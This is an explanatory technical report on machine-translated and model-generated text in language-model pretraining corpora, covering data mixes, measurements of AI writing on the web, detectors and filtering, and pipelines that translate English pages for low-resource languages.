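# Machine-translated and synthetic text in pretraining corpora: effects on model quality and the risk of contamination

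## What machine text is and how it gets into a training corpus

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one mostly through pretraining. They start from a network with random settings, run a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through it, and after each batch adjust the settings to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. They measure the size of the corpus in tokens.

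The early corpora came from books, Wikipedia and web pages, so people had written most of the text. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six openly released models, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are machine text, meaning text that another model wrote, rewrote or translated. The model that produced such text is called its generator.

### How a developer sets the mix

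A corpus is a blend of sources, and the developer decides how much of each to include. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used a simple mix for a small model: 66.7% ordinary web pages, 13.3% educational web pages, 12% computer code, and 8% science and mathematics, measured in tokens. The mathematical documents are on average more than five times as long as the web pages, so the training program has to pick about 45 web pages for every mathematical document to keep these shares. It joins the chosen documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens.

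*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) writes such a mix as a weighted sum, α × natural language + β × code + γ × mathematics, with α + β + γ = 1. Because the weights must sum to 1, a developer who adds machine text at a fixed training budget has to remove other data.

Choosing how much weight to give each kind of text is partly guesswork, because testing many mixes at full size is too expensive. The K2 Team compared three mixes in test runs with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A mix heavy in instruction-and-answer text averaged 40.5 across 13 benchmarks, and a mix heavy in web text averaged 36.6. But formulas fitted to small runs predicted that at 31 billion parameters the web-heavy mix would lead, 57.4 to 55.1, and the team chose that mix. The prediction is uncertain because it extends about 20 times beyond the largest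 model in the fit and 340 times beyond the largest token count. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about small experiments on data, and most published experiments on machine text are small.

### Loss and perplexity

During training the program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

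loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 1/20 every time, its loss is ln 20, about 3.0, and its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/200 the other half also has a perplexity of 20, so models with the same perplexity can have quite different patterns of success and failure.

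In Donaghy and colleagues' run, the loss on text held out from training fell from 6.59 to 2.58, so perplexity fell from roughly 730 to 13. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, since longer tokens are harder to guess. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, therefore used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for every model. The K2 Team instead converted its losses to bits per byte, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity divided by the average number of bytes per token.

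Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the text or whether it is true. The model learns to predict whatever is there.

### One paragraph, three treatments

Machine text comes in three main kinds: translated, rephrased and textbook-style. Take this invented paragraph from a village website:

> The bakery on Mill Lane went belly up last March. Old Hale had baked there since 1971, and his rye kept for a week because he let the dough sour overnight. It's a phone shop now, worse luck.

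To produce translated text, the generator receives a whole document and a target language, such as German. A poor system translates "went belly up" word for word as *ging mit dem Bauch nach oben*, which no German would say of a business. A good one writes *ging pleite* ("went bankrupt"), which is correct but a little flat. Translation gives the corpus German versions of facts and explanations that existed in English, but it doesn't add local content, such as articles about businesses in Saxony. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, who produced about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages for *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), list altered meaning, damaged document structure, and repetitive or unnatural wording as further problems. They warn that even fluent output can be unsuitable if it systematically drops information or strays too far from how people write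 the language. The systematic differences between translated and native text are called translationese.

For **rephrased text**, the generator receives the document and an instruction about form. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used two instructions, one asking for clear prose in the manner of Wikipedia and the other for questions and answers. Under the Wikipedia-style instruction the paragraph might become:

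The bakery on Mill Lane, which opened in 1971, closed last March. Its rye bread stayed fresh for a week because the dough fermented overnight. A phone shop now occupies the building.

This version is tidier, and the explanation about the dough is easier to find. But it leaves out Hale, the writer's regret and anything that sounded like a person talking. It also gives 1971 as the year the bakery opened, when in the original it is the year Hale started. The question-and-answer instruction would instead produce something close to an exam item ("Why did the bread keep for a week?").

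For **textbook-style text**, the generator receives only a topic or an outline. Kang and colleagues drew keywords from web pages and asked for chapters with definitions, examples and exercises. From "sourdough rye" a generator might write:

> Bacteria in a sourdough produce acids as the dough ferments. The acids slow mould growth, so the bread keeps longer. Exercise: Why does a rye loaf fermented overnight outlast one made quickly with baker's yeast?

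The generated text leaves out the bakery but includes chemistry that the village writer never gave, which a learner can use. All of it comes from what the generator learned in training, so any gaps or errors in that knowledge carry over, and there is no original to check the text against.

Real pipelines mix these categories. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, assembled 686,000 synthetic textbooks from passages retrieved from an existing corpus, which is partly rephrasing and partly new composition. The same text can also go through more than one of these processes. About two-fifths of the English text that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat set out to translate consists of question-and-answer pairs that a model had already generated from web pages.

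The K2 Team left most of its machine text unverified, and defends this by treating each token as a label for the text before it. On this view, a document containing "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong label among thousands of good ones, and discarding the document would waste the good ones. The argument is reasonable for scattered errors but weaker when a generator makes the same error across a million documents, because the wrong label is then the one the model is trained on most often.

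### Planned and unplanned machine text

Planned machine text is machine text that the developer adds to the corpus on purpose. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The developer knows which system generated the text and what instruction it was given, can inspect samples, and decides how much of the corpus the text makes up.

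Developers also get machine text from each other's datasets. About 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collections, which mix ordinary web pages with generated material. The K2 Team used the same family of datasets, and about three-quarters of the Nemotron web text it kept is synthetic. The team attributes its 10 trillion synthetic tokens to its own pipelines, so that total seems to exclude the synthetic Nemotron text. The synthetic share of a corpus can therefore depend on whether one counts machine text from other developers.

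Unplanned machine text arrives in a web crawl without a label. Someone runs a shop's pages through a translation program, or has a chatbot write a travel guide, and puts the result online, where the crawler collects it like any other page. The developer doesn't know which generator wrote it or how much of it there is. Planned machine text may be identical, but the developer knows about it and controls its use. Planned text can also become unplanned text in someone else's crawl. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, released English web text translated into 36 languages and marked it as synthetic in the metadata, but they acknowledge that later crawls may collect it and new models may be trained on it.

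Whether such text helps or harms a model depends partly on what it replaces. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had a small model rewrite low-quality web pages as tutorials, then trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on various blends. A model trained only on the best-rated pages of FineWeb, a public web corpus, averaged 11.82 over twelve benchmarks. Replacing half of those pages with the tutorials raised the score to 12.99. A model trained only on DCLM, a different filtered web corpus, averaged 13.77. Replacing half of that corpus with the same tutorials lowered the score to 12.62. Repeated runs in the study varied by half a point at most, so neither change looks like noise.

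Results also depend on which model generates the text and how much of it the corpus contains. With the same four rewriting instructions, text from SmolLM2 led to an average of 16.55, and text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size led to 14.49. Kang and colleagues found that a corpus with one-third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a corpus with two-thirds stayed behind.

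The sentence about acids and mould may be the only explanation of sourdough in a Maltese corpus, but in an English corpus it may displace a baker's own account. If one generator has written it ten thousand times in the English corpus, the model mostly learns that generator's phrasing.

### Three yardsticks, and why they disagree

Researchers judge the resulting models in three main ways. The first is **loss on held-out human text**, which Kang and colleagues took from 14 kinds of English writing and a set of Wikipedia articles. The held-out text has to be human because a model trained on a generator's output will easily predict more of that output, even if it has lost other abilities. The second is **benchmark accuracy**, the share of test questions, often multiple-choice, that the model gets right. The third is **judged fluency**, a rating by people or another model of how natural the model's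 writing is.

Loss averages over every token, but a benchmark score depends on only a few. During a later stage of training, the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model fell by about 28 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, then recovered by the next check, with no matching jump in the training loss. Models can also differ in loss but score about the same on a benchmark. Kunz trained small English models on text machine-translated from 24 languages. The one trained on translations from Northern Sámi had a perplexity of 65.1 on native English web text, against 29.1 for a model trained on native English, but the two scored 67.3% and 67.1% on a grammar test. The test only compares the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, so a model can be bad at predicting English in general and still get the comparison right.

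Benchmarks also give a biased measure of machine text. Rewriting web pages as tables, each with a question and answer attached, raised Niklaus and colleagues' model's score on a reading test by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered it on a test of everyday common sense. The researchers distinguish data that is better in general from data that merely resembles the test format, a difference that a single average score can't show.

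Fluency tests detect differences that multiple-choice questions miss. Idahl and colleagues trained Swedish models on the output of three translation systems of differing quality, and the models' benchmark curves were indistinguishable. They then had models in five languages continue 100 sentence openings each, and another model's fluency judgments matched the quality ranking of the translation systems. The same judge did not rate the models trained on translations as less fluent than models trained on native text. Human raters preferred the native-text model more often in five of six languages, but they made only 482 judgments, about half of them in Swedish.

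I would trust the human raters more here, if there were enough of them.

Model judges may be unreliable on this point. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that current models tend to accept ungrammatical sentences as correct, and *UPDESH* (2025) found a notable gap between human and model judgments of fluency in lower-resource languages. These languages have little digital text, and they are where developers rely on translation most.

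### What the evidence has to settle

How much of the web is already machine text, and can a filter detect it? When a language has little text of its own, does training on text translated from English produce a better model, and does that model work well on what native speakers write? Does rephrasing pages improve a model more than filtering for good pages, and does generating new text from a topic work as well? How much machine text can a corpus contain before a gain becomes a loss, and does that share change as models grow? Do models lose quality or variety over successive generations when each trains on the output of earlier ones, which researchers call model collapse, and do patterns in a generator's output carry over to models trained on it? When a benchmark score rises, did the model learn more, or did its corpus contain a rewritten copy of the test?

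## Unplanned machine text in web crawls: how much there is, what it does and whether it can be filtered out

### Machine translation before chatbots

Free translation programs have been online since 1997, so web crawls contained machine text long before chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) measured this older text in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which FineWeb and DCLM come, by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in.

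Thompson and colleagues started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from web crawls between December 2017 and February 2020. ccMatrix was built with LASER, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. Two sentences in different languages with very similar lists became a pair. The researchers went through these pairs from the closest match to the loosest. A pair started a new group unless one of its sentences was already in a group, in which case the other sentence joined that group. An English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair that share the English sentence therefore end up as one group of three. After deleting near-duplicates, the researchers had 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

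They then sampled a million sentence pairs for each of eight language directions, such as English to German, and scored them with CometQE, a model that estimates translation quality without a human translation for comparison. The average score was 74.5 for pairs from groups of two languages and 68.3 for pairs from groups of eight or more. Scores were lower for the larger groups in all eight directions, and sentence length did not explain the difference.

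The likely reason is cost. A human translator charges for every language, while a website plug-in that produces German will produce Estonian and Swahili for almost nothing. So a sentence that exists in ten languages probably went through a machine, and the lower quality fits that. It proves nothing about any single sentence, since people translated the Bible into far more than eight languages. (In the English sample, religious sentences did become more common as groups grew, from 3.4% to 5.4%.)

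The figure people usually take from the paper, 57.1%, is the share of grouped sentences that belong to groups of three or more languages. It is often misread as the share of the web that is machine-translated, but the collection excludes sentences that have no translation. In those crawls, 9.4% of all unique English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation. Even these percentages include originals, because when a program translates an English article into French, the English sentences count too.

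The problem is worse in low-resource languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix belonged to translation groups spanning 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in such languages. That is plausible, but the share is unknown for the 36 smallest languages in the study, because ccMatrix's published sentence totals cover only the other 54. The method also exaggerates the problem in two ways. LASER rates machine translations as closer to their source than human ones, by nearly 3% on average, so it finds them more easily. Crawlers also follow links from pages to their translations, so they are more likely to collect translated text.

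The choice of text to translate is as much of a problem as the quality of the translation. English sentences in groups of two averaged 104 characters, and those in groups of eight or more averaged 60. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share they labelled as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% in the smallest groups to 40.1% in the largest. When the researchers looked up a hundred of these, most came from articles that take no expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken seriously at work. They guess that someone produced this material in English to earn money from advertisements, then had a program translate it for the same purpose. A developer who plans a translated corpus can choose good English pages, but one who relies on a web crawl for text in a small language gets mostly this low-quality material.

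### How much AI writing there is now

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots became a second large source of unplanned machine text. Researchers measure it with detectors, which are programs trained to recognise word choices and sentence patterns typical of language models.

The simplest of the 2026 measurements is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Pew took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. It scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company Pangram, and counted those that scored 0.2 or more. Pew chose that threshold because it brought the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. About 10% of the July 2026 pages scored 0.2 or more.

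Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, 35% reached the threshold. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code, and they aren't a random sample, so the 35% doesn't describe new pages in general.

Commercial sites contain the most AI writing. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Those last two rates are hard to distinguish from error, because in 2021, when there was almost no AI writing, the detector still flagged about 1% of .com pages and up to 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure for January 2026 is also based on only 669 pages, about five of which were flagged.

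Pew Research Center also counted some features that readers associate with AI writing. From January 2023 to January 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) rose from 34 to 56. A set of words that includes "delve", "interplay" and "testament" rose from 12 to 26. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but stayed rare, at 2.4 per 10,000 words.

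AI writing can't easily explain all of this. The favoured words went from 12 to 21 within the first half of 2023, while the share of flagged .com pages rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. If the newly flagged pages alone caused the jump, roughly one in twelve words on those pages would have to come from the list. A change in which pages the crawler collected seems a more likely cause. Such counts show a trend over several years, but a developer shouldn't use them to estimate how much AI writing a crawl contains.

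As a check on the detector, the center's researchers ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model as well. Pew Research Center reports that the two agreed on 96% of pages, which sounds better than it is. Both flag few pages, so they would agree on about 90% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

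With 0.96 and roughly 0.90, this gives about 0.6, and the reported value is 0.61. That is decent for estimating a trend but rather poor for judging individual pages.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, got around the missing dates by using the date the Internet Archive first saved each page. They sampled pages first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, kept the English ones whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and ran that paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center's dated pages also averaged 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Those pages go back to late 2022, when there was little AI writing, so the average suggests a higher share among the newest ones.

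They also tested whether the web as a whole changed as AI writing grew, by correlating each month's amount of AI writing with properties of the pages sampled that month. Pages became more similar in meaning as AI writing increased (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004), and AI pages resembled one another about a third more than human pages did. A model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people looked them up. The rate of false claims did not rise with AI writing (−0.19, p = 0.27). Pages also did not become significantly more similar in style, measured by how many three-character sequences two pages share (0.24, p = 0.17).

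These monthly tests are weak. With 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect on style. Anything else that changed steadily from 2022 to 2025 would also correlate with AI writing, whether or not AI caused it. The direct comparison between AI pages and human pages is more convincing. If AI pages are more alike, a crawl full of them contains less variety for a model to learn from, which is one reason researchers worry about model collapse.

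Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. In the agency's tests, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of articles that the agency had generated with three recent models.

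Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, have the most thorough design. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, in every language, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form the correction works like this. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. Then

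flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f, and so p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

They estimated f from crawls made before 2022, which they assume contain almost no AI writing, and s from collections of texts of known origin. Both rates vary with language, and f also varies with the kind of site and the length of the text, so they fitted a statistical model that estimates all of these together and accounts for their uncertainty in the result. They used two detectors for English and Open Pangram alone for other languages. They used Pangram's commercial model only as a check, because its errors are too similar to Open Pangram's for it to count as an independent detector.

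By one estimate, about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Source | What it counted | Date | Share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
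| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, primarily AI | early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. A crawl contains old and new pages, so AI writing makes up less of it than of pages published last month. Articles are also the kind of page that companies generate in bulk to attract search traffic, so AI writing could make up 50% of articles but a much lower share of new pages in general.

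The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Both estimates include pages of any age and rely on Open Pangram, and the crawls are a month apart. Visokay and colleagues also found more AI writing in English than in other languages, so an English-only sample should have given the higher number. They dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes login screens and menus that are unlikely to be AI-written. The correction is another difference, but with 10% of pages flagged and f at 1%, the formula gives 24% only if the detector catches fewer than 40% of AI pages, and detectors usually do much better than that in tests. Until someone runs both designs on the same pages, the estimate can't be much more precise than between a tenth and a quarter of crawled pages.

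Findings on the trend also seem to conflict, since Graphite found a plateau from early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same period. Even when AI pages make up a constant share of new pages, their share of a crawl keeps rising as new pages gradually replace old ones. This explains part of the difference, but on its own it would make growth slow down rather than speed up. Perhaps articles reached their plateau first and other kinds of page are now catching up.

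The distribution across sites fits this. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, which reflects how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. In the least connected tier, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI writing. The share was 11.6% in the most connected tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least connected tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since 2021. Adjusting for language, length and type of domain barely changed the pattern.

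All of these estimates leave out most machine translation. Visokay and colleagues treated the 2019 crawls as nearly free of AI text, but those crawls overlap with the ones in which Thompson and colleagues found many machine-translated sentences. A page machine-translated in 2019 therefore counts as human-written in the newer study, so machine translation adds to the amount of machine text estimated there.

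The machine-written share of training tokens can also differ from the share of pages. If 10% of pages are machine-written, they contribute 5% of the tokens when they are half as long as the other pages and 18% when they are twice as long. Developers then discard most of the crawl, so the share also depends on which pages they keep. The filters behind DCLM's main corpus keep about 2% of the raw text. If a filter kept 2% of the human pages and 4% of the machine-written ones, the machine-written share of pages would rise from 10% to 18%. This could happen because filters favour well-organised prose, which chatbots often produce. On the other hand, most large corpora combine many years of crawls, and the older ones dilute the AI writing. Some of the pages counted as machine-written also contain human text that a chatbot only edited.

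### Filtering with a detector

If 100 of the same 1,000 pages are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of human pages removes 90 machine-written pages and 9 human ones. Of the 901 pages left, 10 are machine-written, so the machine-written share drops from 10% to 1.1%. Most developers would accept losing 1% of the human pages for that reduction.

When machine-written pages are rarer, human writing makes up a larger share of what the detector discards. In an older crawl with 10 machine-written pages in 1,000, the same detector removes 9 of them along with about 10 human pages, so more than half of what it discards is human writing. Even a small error rate can remove a lot of text from a large corpus. One percent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, nearly as much as the whole of C4, a web corpus from 2019 that developers still use.

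Real detectors can beat these rates on easy material. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector also missed at most 1% of the texts that three leading models wrote from basic prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. But when the researchers showed the models five passages by an author and asked them to write in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29%.

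Those human passages came from well-known writers, which may be why the results look better than those from the web. Pangram made no mistakes on the passages but wrongly flagged 1.8% of Graphite's human articles. Accuracy also depends on length and language. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars, a free detector, caught 62% of AI text and wrongly flagged 35% of human text when the texts were no longer than ten words. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they didn't use it for those languages. Open Pangram handles other languages, but it is a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and running it over trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing. Hugging Face, which released FineWeb, used 6,000 GPU hours to rate 15 trillion tokens for educational value with a much smaller classifier.

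So a developer can remove most plainly generated English text, but doing so has drawbacks. Whether they are worth accepting depends on how much harm the text does.

### What unplanned machine text does to a model

There is surprisingly little direct evidence of how unplanned machine text affects models. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo pretrained models on three versions of FineWeb: one that kept the machine text, one that left out whatever a detector from the company UncovAI flagged, and one that left out some of the human text instead. They report that machine text "seems to deteriorate the model's capabilities" and that a model trained on less text, all of it human, did better.

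The design is sensible, because the third version helps separate the effect of machine text from the effect of a smaller corpus. But the abstract gives no figure for the damage, and the result depends heavily on what the detector flagged. If it mostly flagged formulaic sales pages, removing them might help even if people wrote them. A large effect would also be odd if the training data was drawn evenly from all of FineWeb, since most of its crawls are older than ChatGPT.

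In 2024, Hugging Face researchers trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each of FineWeb's 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model, and compared their benchmark scores. Models trained on the last few crawls scored well. To check whether AI writing might be involved, the researchers counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, including "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these phrases was roughly flat until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that AI writing doesn't seem to harm a model drastically and might even help, but warned that this may not hold for much larger training runs.

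This is only partly reassuring. Crawls differ in many ways, and the researchers could not explain why some produce better models than others. There was also still little AI writing online when the newest crawl was made, in April 2024. Pew Research Center's detector flagged 3.8% of .com pages in January of that year, compared with 9.4% two years later. Benchmarks also might not show a loss of variety or the spread of a chatbot's style to the new model.

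In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the more radical argument that developers filter out too much text of every kind. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, training models of different sizes and repeating the data for as long as it helped. Filtering worked better for small models, but from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough training.

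They then deliberately added junk documents. Random letter strings did little lasting harm to the larger models, and documents with shuffled words eventually improved them, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

A large model can apparently learn to treat random strings as a separate kind of document, unrelated to the rest. This probably doesn't work for fluent AI writing, which looks like the human text around it. Mohri and colleagues name well-written false content as an example of data that could do harm, but their crawls all date from before 2023, so they didn't test fluent AI writing. Their advice is also a long way from practice. They predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would beat one standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. A single pass over that much text with a trillion-parameter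 model takes about 1.4 × 10^27, roughly 700 times less. Anyone who can't reach about 10^30 operations still benefits from filtering and has to choose between methods.

### Other defences

Ordinary quality filters won't remove machine text, since they mostly check form. Typical rules remove pages with many repeated lines, or English pages that rarely use words like "the" and "of", and chatbot prose easily passes both. Even generated nonsense can pass standard filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such pages in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb.

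An alternative is to judge a whole dataset at once. A developer who is offered a dataset of unknown origin mainly needs to know whether to use it, and errors on single documents matter less when they average out. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) computes three statistics for each document. The first is the variety of its vocabulary. The second is how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off from common to rare ones, because language models tend to underuse rare ones. The third is how much the losses of three small language models differ when they predict the text, on the theory that they disagree less about machine text.

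The program averages each statistic over the corpus, leaving out the most extreme documents, and compares the result with human text from before chatbots. If f is the list of three averages, μ the corresponding list for the human text, and Σ a table of how much the statistics vary and how they move together, the score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a corpus is compared with human text, without counting the same deviation twice when two statistics are correlated.

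The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited so far. In the main test, the researchers built corpora of 20 documents by mixing a few human sentences with their own repetitive templates. The score tracked the share of templates well (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary variety alone did better (0.97). A related test used real model output, but it compared only 12 generated documents with 12 clean ones at a time. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with the obvious alternative of running an ordinary detector on every document and averaging the results.

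The program's false positive rate depended on which documents were used to set its threshold. When the threshold came from the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the program wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, against a target of 5%. When it came from a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was close to the target in every domain. Those samples were also mostly templates, but any developer who tunes a filter on a handful of pages could have the same problem.

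Computing time is another obstacle. The three-model statistic takes 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, although graphics processors would be much faster. When Myakala and colleagues used the score to remove the worst parts of a contaminated corpus, they saw no gain, because the contamination hadn't hurt their small model. Once they removed more than the contaminated part, the model began to lose facts.

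Thompson and colleagues suggest a more specific test for machine translation, which is to remove sentences that exist in many languages. This requires no judgment about style and should work best in low-resource languages, where detectors are least reliable. The developer would have to exempt the original language, or the filter would remove the English source too. It would also remove scripture and other texts that people have translated widely. The developer would need to search again for matching sentences, since ccMatrix stops in early 2020. It takes less work to drop pages that contain the code of common translation plug-ins. However, the makers of Paracrawl, another collection of translated web text, told the researchers that such rules remove most of their sentence pairs in low-resource languages that popular translation programs support, so a developer working on one of those languages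 may not have much text left.

Developers could also favour well-connected sites, where AI writing is less common but still appears on more than a tenth of pages. This would cause a large loss of human writing, because the least connected tier includes the village website with the story about Hale's rye and most pages by people who write about their own street.

Using older archives is the surest way to avoid chatbot text. Common Crawl's snapshots go back more than a decade before ChatGPT, and the 240 trillion tokens that Mohri and colleagues worked with all come from that period, so raw English text is plentiful. But old snapshots still contain machine translation, they have little text in small languages, and a model trained only on them would know nothing of later events. They may be most useful as a reference. Visokay and colleagues and Myakala and colleagues both use older text to see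 how a detector behaves when there is no AI writing to find.

The remaining option is to record where text comes from when it is published, as Idahl and colleagues did for their translated corpus. Some generators can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a program can recognise. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks too easy to get around and prefer cryptographic proof that a person wrote something. These methods all depend on cooperation, and someone who fills a website with machine translations to sell advertising has no reason to cooperate. Labels in a page's code also disappear when a developer extracts the plain text, unless the pipeline saves them separately. Proof of human authorship would exist only for new pages whose owners obtained it, so most of the older human writing that developers want to keep would lack it.

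## Translating English text to train models in other languages

HPLT, a European academic consortium, has built one of the largest open collections of web text in languages other than English. The release described in *HPLT 3.0* (2025) covers nearly 200 combinations of language and script. Idahl and colleagues count 659 billion tokens of Spanish in it but only about 1 billion of Maltese. Some of the Maltese is probably machine-translated text that was collected unintentionally. A developer who wants a good Maltese model can't get much more text by crawling, because there aren't many more Maltese pages. The obvious alternative is to pick good English pages and translate them.

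### The pipeline

The first step is to choose which English documents to translate. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, randomly sampled 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. For their MultiSynt/MT corpus, Idahl and colleagues took 155 million documents, also about 100 billion tokens, from the top-rated non-synthetic pages of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus.

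Most dedicated translation models handle one sentence at a time, so a program next splits each document into sentences. Idahl and colleagues also merged pieces shorter than 256 characters and split those longer than 1,024, because translation runs much faster when the inputs in a batch have similar lengths.

The translation model then generates each target sentence token by token. It can pick the most probable token at every step, as Wang and colleagues did, or keep several candidate translations and choose the best at the end. Idahl and colleagues kept four candidates for their smaller models. Afterwards, a program joins the sentences in their original order and restores the line breaks. Both teams also recorded which English document each translation came from, so researchers can match the same page across languages.

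Both teams relied on filtering the English text before translating it, and NVIDIA's experience suggests this is the safer order. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and then ran its quality classifiers on the translations. After training began, the team noticed that some uninformative pages, such as ads and everyday conversations, were getting high scores. This is plausibly because translation tidies up the form of a text, and the classifiers' scores depend partly on form.

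Finally, the developer mixes the documents and trains on them like any other text. Wang and colleagues drew documents at random from all their languages, so versions of the same page in different languages rarely appeared close together during training.

Translation adds tokens much faster than it adds information. Wang and colleagues' corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, but they come from about 97 million English documents, each included in ten languages. The tokenizer inflates the total further by splitting text in less familiar languages into smaller pieces. The same documents take 115 billion tokens in English, 144 billion in French, 201 billion in Welsh and 311 billion in Arabic. The average Arabic document is 3,201 tokens long, which is more than the 2,048 tokens the model can process at once.

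### Small translation models and large ones

Wang and colleagues used NLLB-200-1.3B, a sentence-level model with 1.3 billion parameters from a family that covers 200 languages. They explain in their preprint that they chose a small model to see whether fairly rough translations would still be useful. Idahl and colleagues used even smaller models, OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT, which have 75 to 230 million parameters and together cover all 36 languages of MultiSynt/MT. For some of these languages they also used Tower+, a family of large language models specialised in translation. They used the version with 9 billion parameters for 16 languages and the one with 72 billion for five.

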